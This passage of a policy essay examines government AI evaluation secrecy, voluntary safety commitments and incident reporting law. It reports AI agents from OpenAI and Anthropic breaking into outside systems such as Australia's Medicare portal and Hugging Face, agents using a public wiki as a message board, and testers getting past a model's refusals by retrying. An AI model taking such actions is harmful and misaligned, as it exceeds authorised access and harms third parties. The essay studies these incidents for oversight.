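Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing. In a letter of 30 June to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, he argued that published research helps American companies compete. He cited CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, saying businesses could use it to avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 less than three weeks later, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

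The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, which is late given Budd's letter. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### A review process nobody outside can read

The rules of the voluntary framework are also secret. In July the government was negotiating with AI companies over standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* cites unnamed people familiar with an August meeting, who said that officials briefed a handful of companies on the finished framework and told them the government wouldn't publish it. The same people said officials still planned a public event to promote the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing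 AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Secrecy may weaken the scheme, because a developer can't sensibly volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the officials' briefing largely left out open-source developers. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them, while smaller rivals have to guess. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order's ban on mandatory licences counts against that description, but outsiders can't check how the framework works in practice.

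The Semafor columnist's more charitable explanation is that the science of testing is too new for the government to have much to hide. But if so, publishing the framework would reveal little sensitive information.

The arguments for classifying test results don't apply to most of these rules. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days a review takes, which office receives the model or how a company can dispute a finding. The threshold for a covered model is a harder case because a developer that knew it exactly could tune a model to score just below it. The threshold might also reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA. The government could keep the threshold secret and publish the rest. When the Semafor reporters asked why the whole framework was private, the White House didn't respond.

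### What the British institute published

UK AISI has published cyber results for named American models, including one that was not on general sale. It published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* after Anthropic announced the model in April. The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

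The institute continued publishing after the American order. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through their developers. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. UK AISI explained that this gap gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Hospitals and banks can plan around the estimate only if they can see it, and the government can't brief every such organisation in private.

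UK AISI also published details that an attacker might use. It reported that a long run against a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also reported getting past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by retrying a few times. These details would help an attacker choose a model, although anyone with an account could find them in an afternoon.

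The public case for the American pause includes no example of an attacker using a published government evaluation. Neither Huston's reply to the Journal nor the June order addresses the point. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because an attacker who picked a model for its published score would leave little trace of the reason. It would also be hard to separate the effect of a government report from that of developers' own announcements, such as Anthropic's about Mythos Preview. So nobody has publicly shown whether these reports caused harm.

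### Where the line falls in one evaluation

A government could publish its methods and main findings and withhold the details that would help someone carry out an attack. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a good test of this compromise. UK AISI and CAISI ran the model on ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. They also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The table sorts the facts from such an evaluation.

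| Fact | Publish or withhold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench | Publish | The test is public, so others can repeat it |
| It gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks; the leading American models averaged 20 | Publish | Defenders learn the size of the gap without learning how to attack |
| It reached step 17 of the network attack on average and finished once in ten tries | Publish | Operators of small, poorly defended networks need the warning |
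| The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms | Publish | Without this, readers would overrate the danger |
| Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | Publish | Anyone with the model can find this out |
| The names of the American models in the comparison | Publish once the models are on general sale | Operators need to know which tools they may face |
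| What each step of the network attack involves | Withhold | Developers could train on it, and attackers could study it |
| The prompts and the working attack code | Withhold | An attacker could reuse them |
| Any comparison with real targets or intelligence | Classify | It would show what the government knows |

The two institutes made almost the same choices. They published every finding in the first five rows and left out the attack code and detailed steps. The main difference is that they didn't name the American models, although CAISI had named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its GLM-5.2 assessment six days earlier.

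Leaving out the names made the results harder to interpret. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the best American score on ExploitBench was 57.2%, for Mythos Preview. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the unnamed American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The testers may have used newer models or changed how they ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which. The difference matters to operators because newer models would mean that the threat had grown within weeks. Governments can have a reason to withhold the name of an unreleased model, since thieves could learn what to steal and rivals what is coming, but that reason mostly disappears when the model goes on sale.

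When the public sees only summary findings from private tests, it still has to trust the tester. Governments could reduce the need for that trust by letting a few outside researchers with security clearances repeat the tests and say publicly whether they agree with the findings. The June order could permit this, because it allows agencies to share assessments with researchers.

In biology the government has to withhold more. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't publish the questions or measure whether the answers were correct. Readers learned that the model's safeguards were weaker, but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Accuracy scores for each topic would show that, but they would also show anyone trying to make a weapon which model to use for each step.

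An overall score reveals far less. DualChem tests models on 600 private chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Models answered about half correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop. Safety officials can learn from these scores that even the best model gets about a third of the answers wrong, but the scores would give a poisoner almost no information.

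Some details need to stay secret only temporarily. A working attack on a flaw becomes less dangerous once most people have installed the patch, and a launch date stops being commercially sensitive on the day of the launch. A classified assessment should therefore have a date on which officials review whether to publish it. The June order sets no such date, so a result could stay secret long after the reason for secrecy has passed.

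## Whether companies tell governments without being made to

Officials can't decide whether to classify or publish a finding until someone tells them about it. Supporters of private governance expect developers to volunteer important information, while supporters of a reporting duty expect them to withhold whatever is embarrassing. Until 2026, both sides relied mainly on companies' promises and the experience of other industries as evidence. Then models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, and people could compare when each company learned of the break-ins and when it disclosed them.

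### Promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined them a year later. One commitment was to share information with governments and with each other about safety risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks how well the 16 companies kept the commitments.

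They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

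| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | 12.5% |

Every company met the first indicator because it belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Wang and colleagues didn't count membership as sharing with governments, because they found no evidence that members gave the government anything confidential through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing with governments, because they had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

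The 12.5% may understate how much companies told governments, because a company that briefed an intelligence agency every month without disclosing it would have scored zero. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they may not have been free to reveal what they told a government. The indicator could also overstate how much a company shared, since OpenAI and Anthropic met it by opening a channel, regardless of what they later sent through it.

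The number is also out of date. Google and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, so the same check would now count at least four of the 16 companies. Some of the other signatories largely don't develop models and may have had little to tell. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which do develop models, averaged 74% across all 30 indicators, compared with 41% for the other ten.

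The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract but 22.9% according to its results, and the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure. The low scores may partly reflect sensible secrecy, but for each indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

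*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded a later set of promises, the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul to explain how they would manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

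These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The frameworks' wording is more worrying. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", so an outsider could rarely show that they had broken a promise. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for risks nobody had yet identified. The incidents of 2026 showed how much this matters, because a company can't report a danger it hasn't noticed.

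### What the companies did in 2026

The table gives the known dates for six incidents, with empty cells for unknown dates. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
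|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in tests dating back to April | | | European Commission, before Anthropic went public | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents use DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board, 11 May to 2 July | | | European Commission, by 9 September | By 9 September |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, to the agency affected | 24 September, by the Australian government |
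| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | | European Commission, before OpenAI went public | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI disclosed its role later that month |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems | | | No formal report to the EU AI Office | |
| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government system, around the start of October | | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | |

All six incidents in the table involve OpenAI or Anthropic. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge. He was responding to a lawsuit and had a reason to spread the blame. But if he is right, Google and Meta have had similar problems, and the table covers only the companies whose incidents became public.

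The Medicare case has the fullest record, because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

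The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information it accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But while the breach was undiscovered, neither the company nor the government knew how small the harm was.

### Slow discovery and slow reporting

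By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, then at least another 29 to tell the government. A duty to report would have shortened only the second delay. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The victim hadn't noticed the breach, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's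 email.

A legal duty to monitor models during training and testing would deal with slow discovery more directly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has proposed such a duty. Its amendment to SB 53 would require developers to watch for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and that this was how it had alerted New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case, and the account is OpenAI's own, but the improvement is large.

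In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim disclosed the attack first, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that relied entirely on developers for information would have learned of the attack later than anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach is harder to excuse. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff at the agency. Both explanations are plausible, and neither amounts to concealment. But OpenAI didn't need to finish validating the facts before giving a first warning, as Kwon conceded when he said it was better to tell people something had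 happened "even with partial information".

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost and so a weak source, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email arrived. If so, the company missed an easy chance to tell a senior minister about a breach that its security team had recorded weeks earlier. Altman may not have known about the breach, but a legal deadline would have given his staff a reason to tell him.

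OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after it arrived. The public learned on 24 September, two weeks after the agency could have known. The silence during those two weeks suited officials at least as much as it suited OpenAI, since the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek the company's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement".

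### Whether the companies reported under any law

OpenAI told Australia about a breach without being required to. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. This is the best evidence in industry's favour, because most of those organisations probably had no other way of finding out.

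The European notices are harder to classify as voluntary. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Those conversations followed from the AI Act's reporting duty, and the Commission was days away from gaining the power to fine providers.

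OpenAI also filed a formal report on the wiki. Four outside researchers had traced 14,666 edits on the site to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the company's report but did not give the date. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the report arrived "without undue delay", as the Act requires, or only after the researchers had finished their work.

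Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI, although the company had not formally reported it. Informal contact can pass on the facts quickly, but a formal report also commits the company to an account of what happened and what it has done to fix the problem, which the regulator can later check.

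The European and Australian cases allow a rough comparison of how OpenAI acted with and without a legal duty to report. The Commission heard about the Hugging Face attack within 11 days of OpenAI's discovery, while Australia did not hear about Medicare for at least 29 days. This is only weak evidence that a duty helps, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. The duty also did not produce a formal report on RubyGems.

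SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported anything under the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address such incidents.

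The lawsuit may make voluntary reports rarer. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and a company's lawyers may conclude that each incident it discloses will be added to a similar count. He is suing over how OpenAI ran its tests, not over its decision to disclose, and it would be odd if disclosure excused carelessness. But a developer with an undisclosed incident now has a stronger financial reason to stay silent, and a duty to report would have to outweigh that reason.

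### What the Australian review concluded

The Australian government had its own agencies carry out a rapid review of the Medicare breach, separate from the parliamentary inquiry that questioned Kwon. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The third is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes it. The reporting would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions a model's developers did not intend.

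Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that reporting would be mandatory, going further than just considering it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that did not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents or that refused independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

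The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and hasn't yet said how many days companies will have to report. According to HeadTopics, those that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. HeadTopics also says the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has not published the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so outsiders can't see how it weighed mandatory against voluntary reporting.

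OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", since OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions. By 18 September, OpenAI was reportedly promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. But a company can change a deadline it has set for itself, and these deadlines were for publication, which is of little use to a victim that needs to fix a security hole immediately.

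The companies' support for a duty is useful evidence that it would place little burden on a well-meaning developer, even if they gave that support while apologising in front of politicians. Their support doesn't show how the same developer would behave without a duty when under less pressure. OpenAI's reporting improved in autumn 2026 under pressure from a prime minister, several regulators and the press, and that pressure may not last.

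### A cyber exchange that shrank

Older voluntary schemes have run long enough to show what happens once attention fades. Since 2016 the US government has offered Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and agencies automatically exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server. A federal statute protects companies that take part.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) that participation in the service had dropped to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. An important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA, which runs the service, had no strategy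 for recruiting and keeping contributors.

The decline suggests that legal protection and a free service may not be enough to keep companies sharing. A participant that only receives indicators benefits as much as one that also sends them, so each has a reason to leave the sending to others. AI developers have the same incentive, although six companies can see who is contributing far more easily than hundreds can.

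The volume figures for cyber indicators don't apply to AI incidents. A cyber indicator is a small, standard item that a machine can send by the million, while a model breaking into a government portal is a rare event that somebody has to investigate and explain. If reports of such events fell from 100 to seven, companies might be reporting less or their models might have become safer. An exchange between a handful of developers would also be more fragile. Losing one contributor badly damaged a large American scheme, and losing OpenAI would have removed most of the incidents in the table above.

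### Aviation's neutral collector

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person, add the report to a public database and send an alert to the FAA or others if the danger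 is urgent.

A pilot who reports a breach gains limited protection. Under the FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The breach must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

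NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This shows that people will volunteer their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the collector. But the total doesn't indicate how many mistakes go unreported, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people know about the scheme.

Two parts of the design would suit AI well. Companies could be less afraid of incriminating themselves, the fear Ball describes, if the collector had no power to punish them, and a time limit on protection gives them a reason to report quickly. If reporting the Medicare breach within ten days of discovering it would have protected OpenAI, its lawyers would have had a reason to send the email in August. The Australian plan to protect those who report on time uses the same incentive.

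Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an agent that escaped from a large training run could come from only a few companies, and readers would soon guess which. A collector could still publish the general lesson without the details, though it would be less useful. It could also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does from individual pilots, but readers might still be able to identify the employer.

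The incentive is also weaker because an AI developer may be the only party that knows about an incident, as OpenAI was with Medicare. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that a controller has probably seen it on radar, so protection from a penalty is worth having. That protection is worth little to a company that doesn't expect anyone to find out. It would be worth more if regulators could inspect the company's monitoring records, or if concealment risked a large fine.

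NASA's scheme also operates inside a heavily regulated industry. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents, and the FAA can punish a pilot who did not report. Aviation is therefore good evidence for voluntary reporting of near misses, but much weaker evidence for letting companies decide whether to report serious incidents. Under that model, OpenAI could have reported a minor escape inside a sealed test to a neutral collector, but it would have had to report promptly to the Australian government about Medicare.

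## Whether governments can protect the information and use it fairly

A company that reports an incident to the government loses control of the information it shares. Hackers may steal it, a records request or court order may make it public, or another agency may use it against the company. Each risk needs its own remedy, such as encryption against theft or a confidentiality law against public disclosure.

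### Theft from government systems

In January 2024 an intruder broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a system that private companies had used to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they kept and how they guarded them. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the files could include the quantity of each chemical, the location of security features and the types of fence, lock and alarm. The system also held personal details of 506,191 people whom the companies had submitted for terrorist vetting, according to a Department of Homeland Security notice to Congress published by Senator Chuck Grassley (2025).

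The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. On 19 January, four days before the earliest date it gives for the intrusion, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect against flaws in Ivanti's products. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote that the agency had quickly followed its own order. The intruder nevertheless installed a hidden program on the device and used it several times over two days. The same flaws exposed a second system, CISA Gateway, which Grassley feared held critical information about how American infrastructure operates.

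Investigators did not confirm any theft. CISA had encrypted the chemical data and found no sign that the intruder had got past the Ivanti device. However, according to the notice to Congress, CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the old system recorded too little of what happened inside it. Copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment as the data, although CISA said the intruder could not have seen the keys.

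CISA was also slow to tell the companies. It wrote to them on 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion (CISA, 2024), whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The comparison is a little unfair to CISA, because it had also briefed groups that represented the companies, and the press had reported the intrusion by March. But a much earlier direct warning would have helped a plant that needed to change its locks.

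Hackers have stolen information from another government system, the database through which listed companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleged in 2019 that hackers had taken unpublished earnings reports from the database in 2016, and that traders had used them to make at least $4.1 million. A report on an unpatched software flaw would be tempting for the same reason, because a thief could profit from it until it became public.

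### The developers' own security

Developers have security problems too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of how its technology worked, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI computing.

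These cases are too few to show whether governments or developers guard secrets better. The public record may also make governments look worse than they are. Federal law required the Department of Homeland Security to tell Congress about the chemical intrusion, while OpenAI could keep its breach private for over a year.

Sending a report to the government creates a second copy that thieves could steal. If they have a 5% chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and, independently, a 5% chance of stealing the government's, the chance that they get at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. Sharing the report would therefore nearly double the risk of theft, even if the government protected it as well as the developer does.

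Pooling reports also makes a break-in more rewarding. Suppose an attacker values each report at 2 and expects a break-in to cost 30. One developer's ten reports are worth only 20, so the attacker leaves them alone. If an office holds ten reports from each of six developers, they are worth 120, and the attack is worthwhile unless breaking into the office costs at least four times as much. The reports may also be worth more together, because a thief can compare them to find the developer with the weakest safeguards.

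CISA will soon hold many more incident reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. One security expert estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The duty begins only when CISA issues its final rule, which was still pending in September 2026.

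The best protection against theft is to store less. CISA's vetting programme stopped collecting personal data in July 2023, but the data was still in the system when the intruder got in six months later. A deletion date would have removed some of the risk with almost no effort. An AI agency could also store less by receiving only a short notice of an incident and reading the attack code or test prompts on the developer's premises. The developer would then control the evidence, so the agency would need a right to inspect it and a rule forbidding the developer to alter it.

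### Freedom of information law

Anyone can ask an American federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. A leading case on the meaning of "confidential" concerned safety reports much like those a frontier developer might send an agency.

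The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, collected reports of mishaps at its members' plants. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission keep them private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the commission to refuse. The court held that commercial information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The group argued that the commission could have ordered the industry to provide the reports, but the court found that the commission did not have to.

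Information that an agency had compelled received weaker protection than information given voluntarily. To keep it secret, the agency usually had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. Under that rule, AI incident reports required by law could have been more exposed to disclosure than voluntary ones.

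The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked for each store's food stamp revenue. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Nobody has to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary, so an AI agency would be wise to give one in writing.

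These rulings should protect a jailbreak or a test result that a developer has kept private, whether or not the law required the developer to report it. Some doubt remains because a 2016 amendment allows an agency to withhold a record only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and judges have disagreed about how this applies to commercial information. A developer also can't claim confidentiality for facts it has already published.

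The exemption doesn't apply to Congress, which can publish what an agency sends it. Grassley published the notice about the chemical intrusion although the department had marked it "For Official Use Only". He had good reason, since the notice gave a more candid account than CISA had given publicly. But a developer could reasonably expect Congress to publish an embarrassing report in the same way.

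### Special protections for safety and security reports

A federal programme for "protected critical infrastructure information" offers stronger guarantees. A company that voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security private information about the security of critical infrastructure can ask for this protection. The programme exempts the information from federal and state public records laws and prevents its direct use in civil lawsuits without the company's consent. Officials who knowingly disclose the information without permission can go to prison.

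A developer could probably use this programme to report that its model can break into a particular industrial controller, because the report concerns the security of a power plant or a factory. It would have more difficulty reporting on the model itself, because a frontier model isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and a finding that it could help make a pathogen doesn't concern the security of a particular facility. The programme also covers only voluntary reports, so a developer couldn't rely on it for a report the law required.

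California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records law, whether or not they contain commercial information. The state can still send a report to the legislature or a federal agency after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A copy that reaches a federal agency falls under federal records law. From 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year, though readers may guess which company is involved.

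Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They must also request only the information they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule addresses the weakness that the chemical intrusion exposed. But Article 78 doesn't stop the AI Office from using a company's information to fine that company, since enforcement is one of the office's purposes.

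### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already passed a law to encourage companies to share cyber warnings. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why the law was needed. In May 2000, a sharing organisation for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices. Companies at the time feared that sharing such information could expose their secrets and lead to antitrust investigations or shareholder lawsuits.

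The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from antitrust claims and lawsuits for sharing signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, with each other or the government. It also exempts what they share from freedom of information requests and stops regulators from using it against them. Congress could use the same limit on regulators to encourage AI companies to report dangers.

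Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Companies went without its protections for over six weeks before Congress restored them until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again for a few days, until a law signed on 3 February extended it through September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December before the Act could lapse again.

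A long extension of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to threaten social media companies in order to restrict speech. The House has put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep the extension, but the Senate had not started debating its own version of the bill.

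The short extensions seem to have done less damage than people feared a complete lapse would do. A congressional staff member quoted by CNAS had predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel, who runs a threat-sharing organisation and co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. AI developers may be among them, since they are relatively new to this kind of sharing.

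### AI safety information outside the Act

The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator describes, for example, a software vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or the harm from an attack. The threat must be to a computer system or the information on it. The table shows how these definitions apply to AI safety information.

| Information | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
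|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in a web browser | Yes | The Act lists security vulnerabilities |
| A method that thieves used to copy model weights | Yes | It describes an attack on a computer system |
| Hidden instructions that make an AI agent leak its user's email | Probably | They defeat controls that protect information |
| A break-in by a developer's own agents at another company | Probably | The agents attacked a computer system, although Congress had human attackers in mind |
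| Distillation through ordinary user accounts | Doubtful | The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service |
| A jailbreak that makes a model answer questions about pathogens | Probably not | The safeguard protects the public, not a computer system |
| A test result showing that a model could help make a biological weapon | No | The danger is not to a computer system |
| Training plans and expected abilities | No | They don't describe a threat |

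Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the Act should mention distillation attacks. He is probably right about cyber attacks, which are his field. Judging from the table, the larger gap seems to be in biology and in evaluations of unreleased models. CNAS adds that the government's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI.

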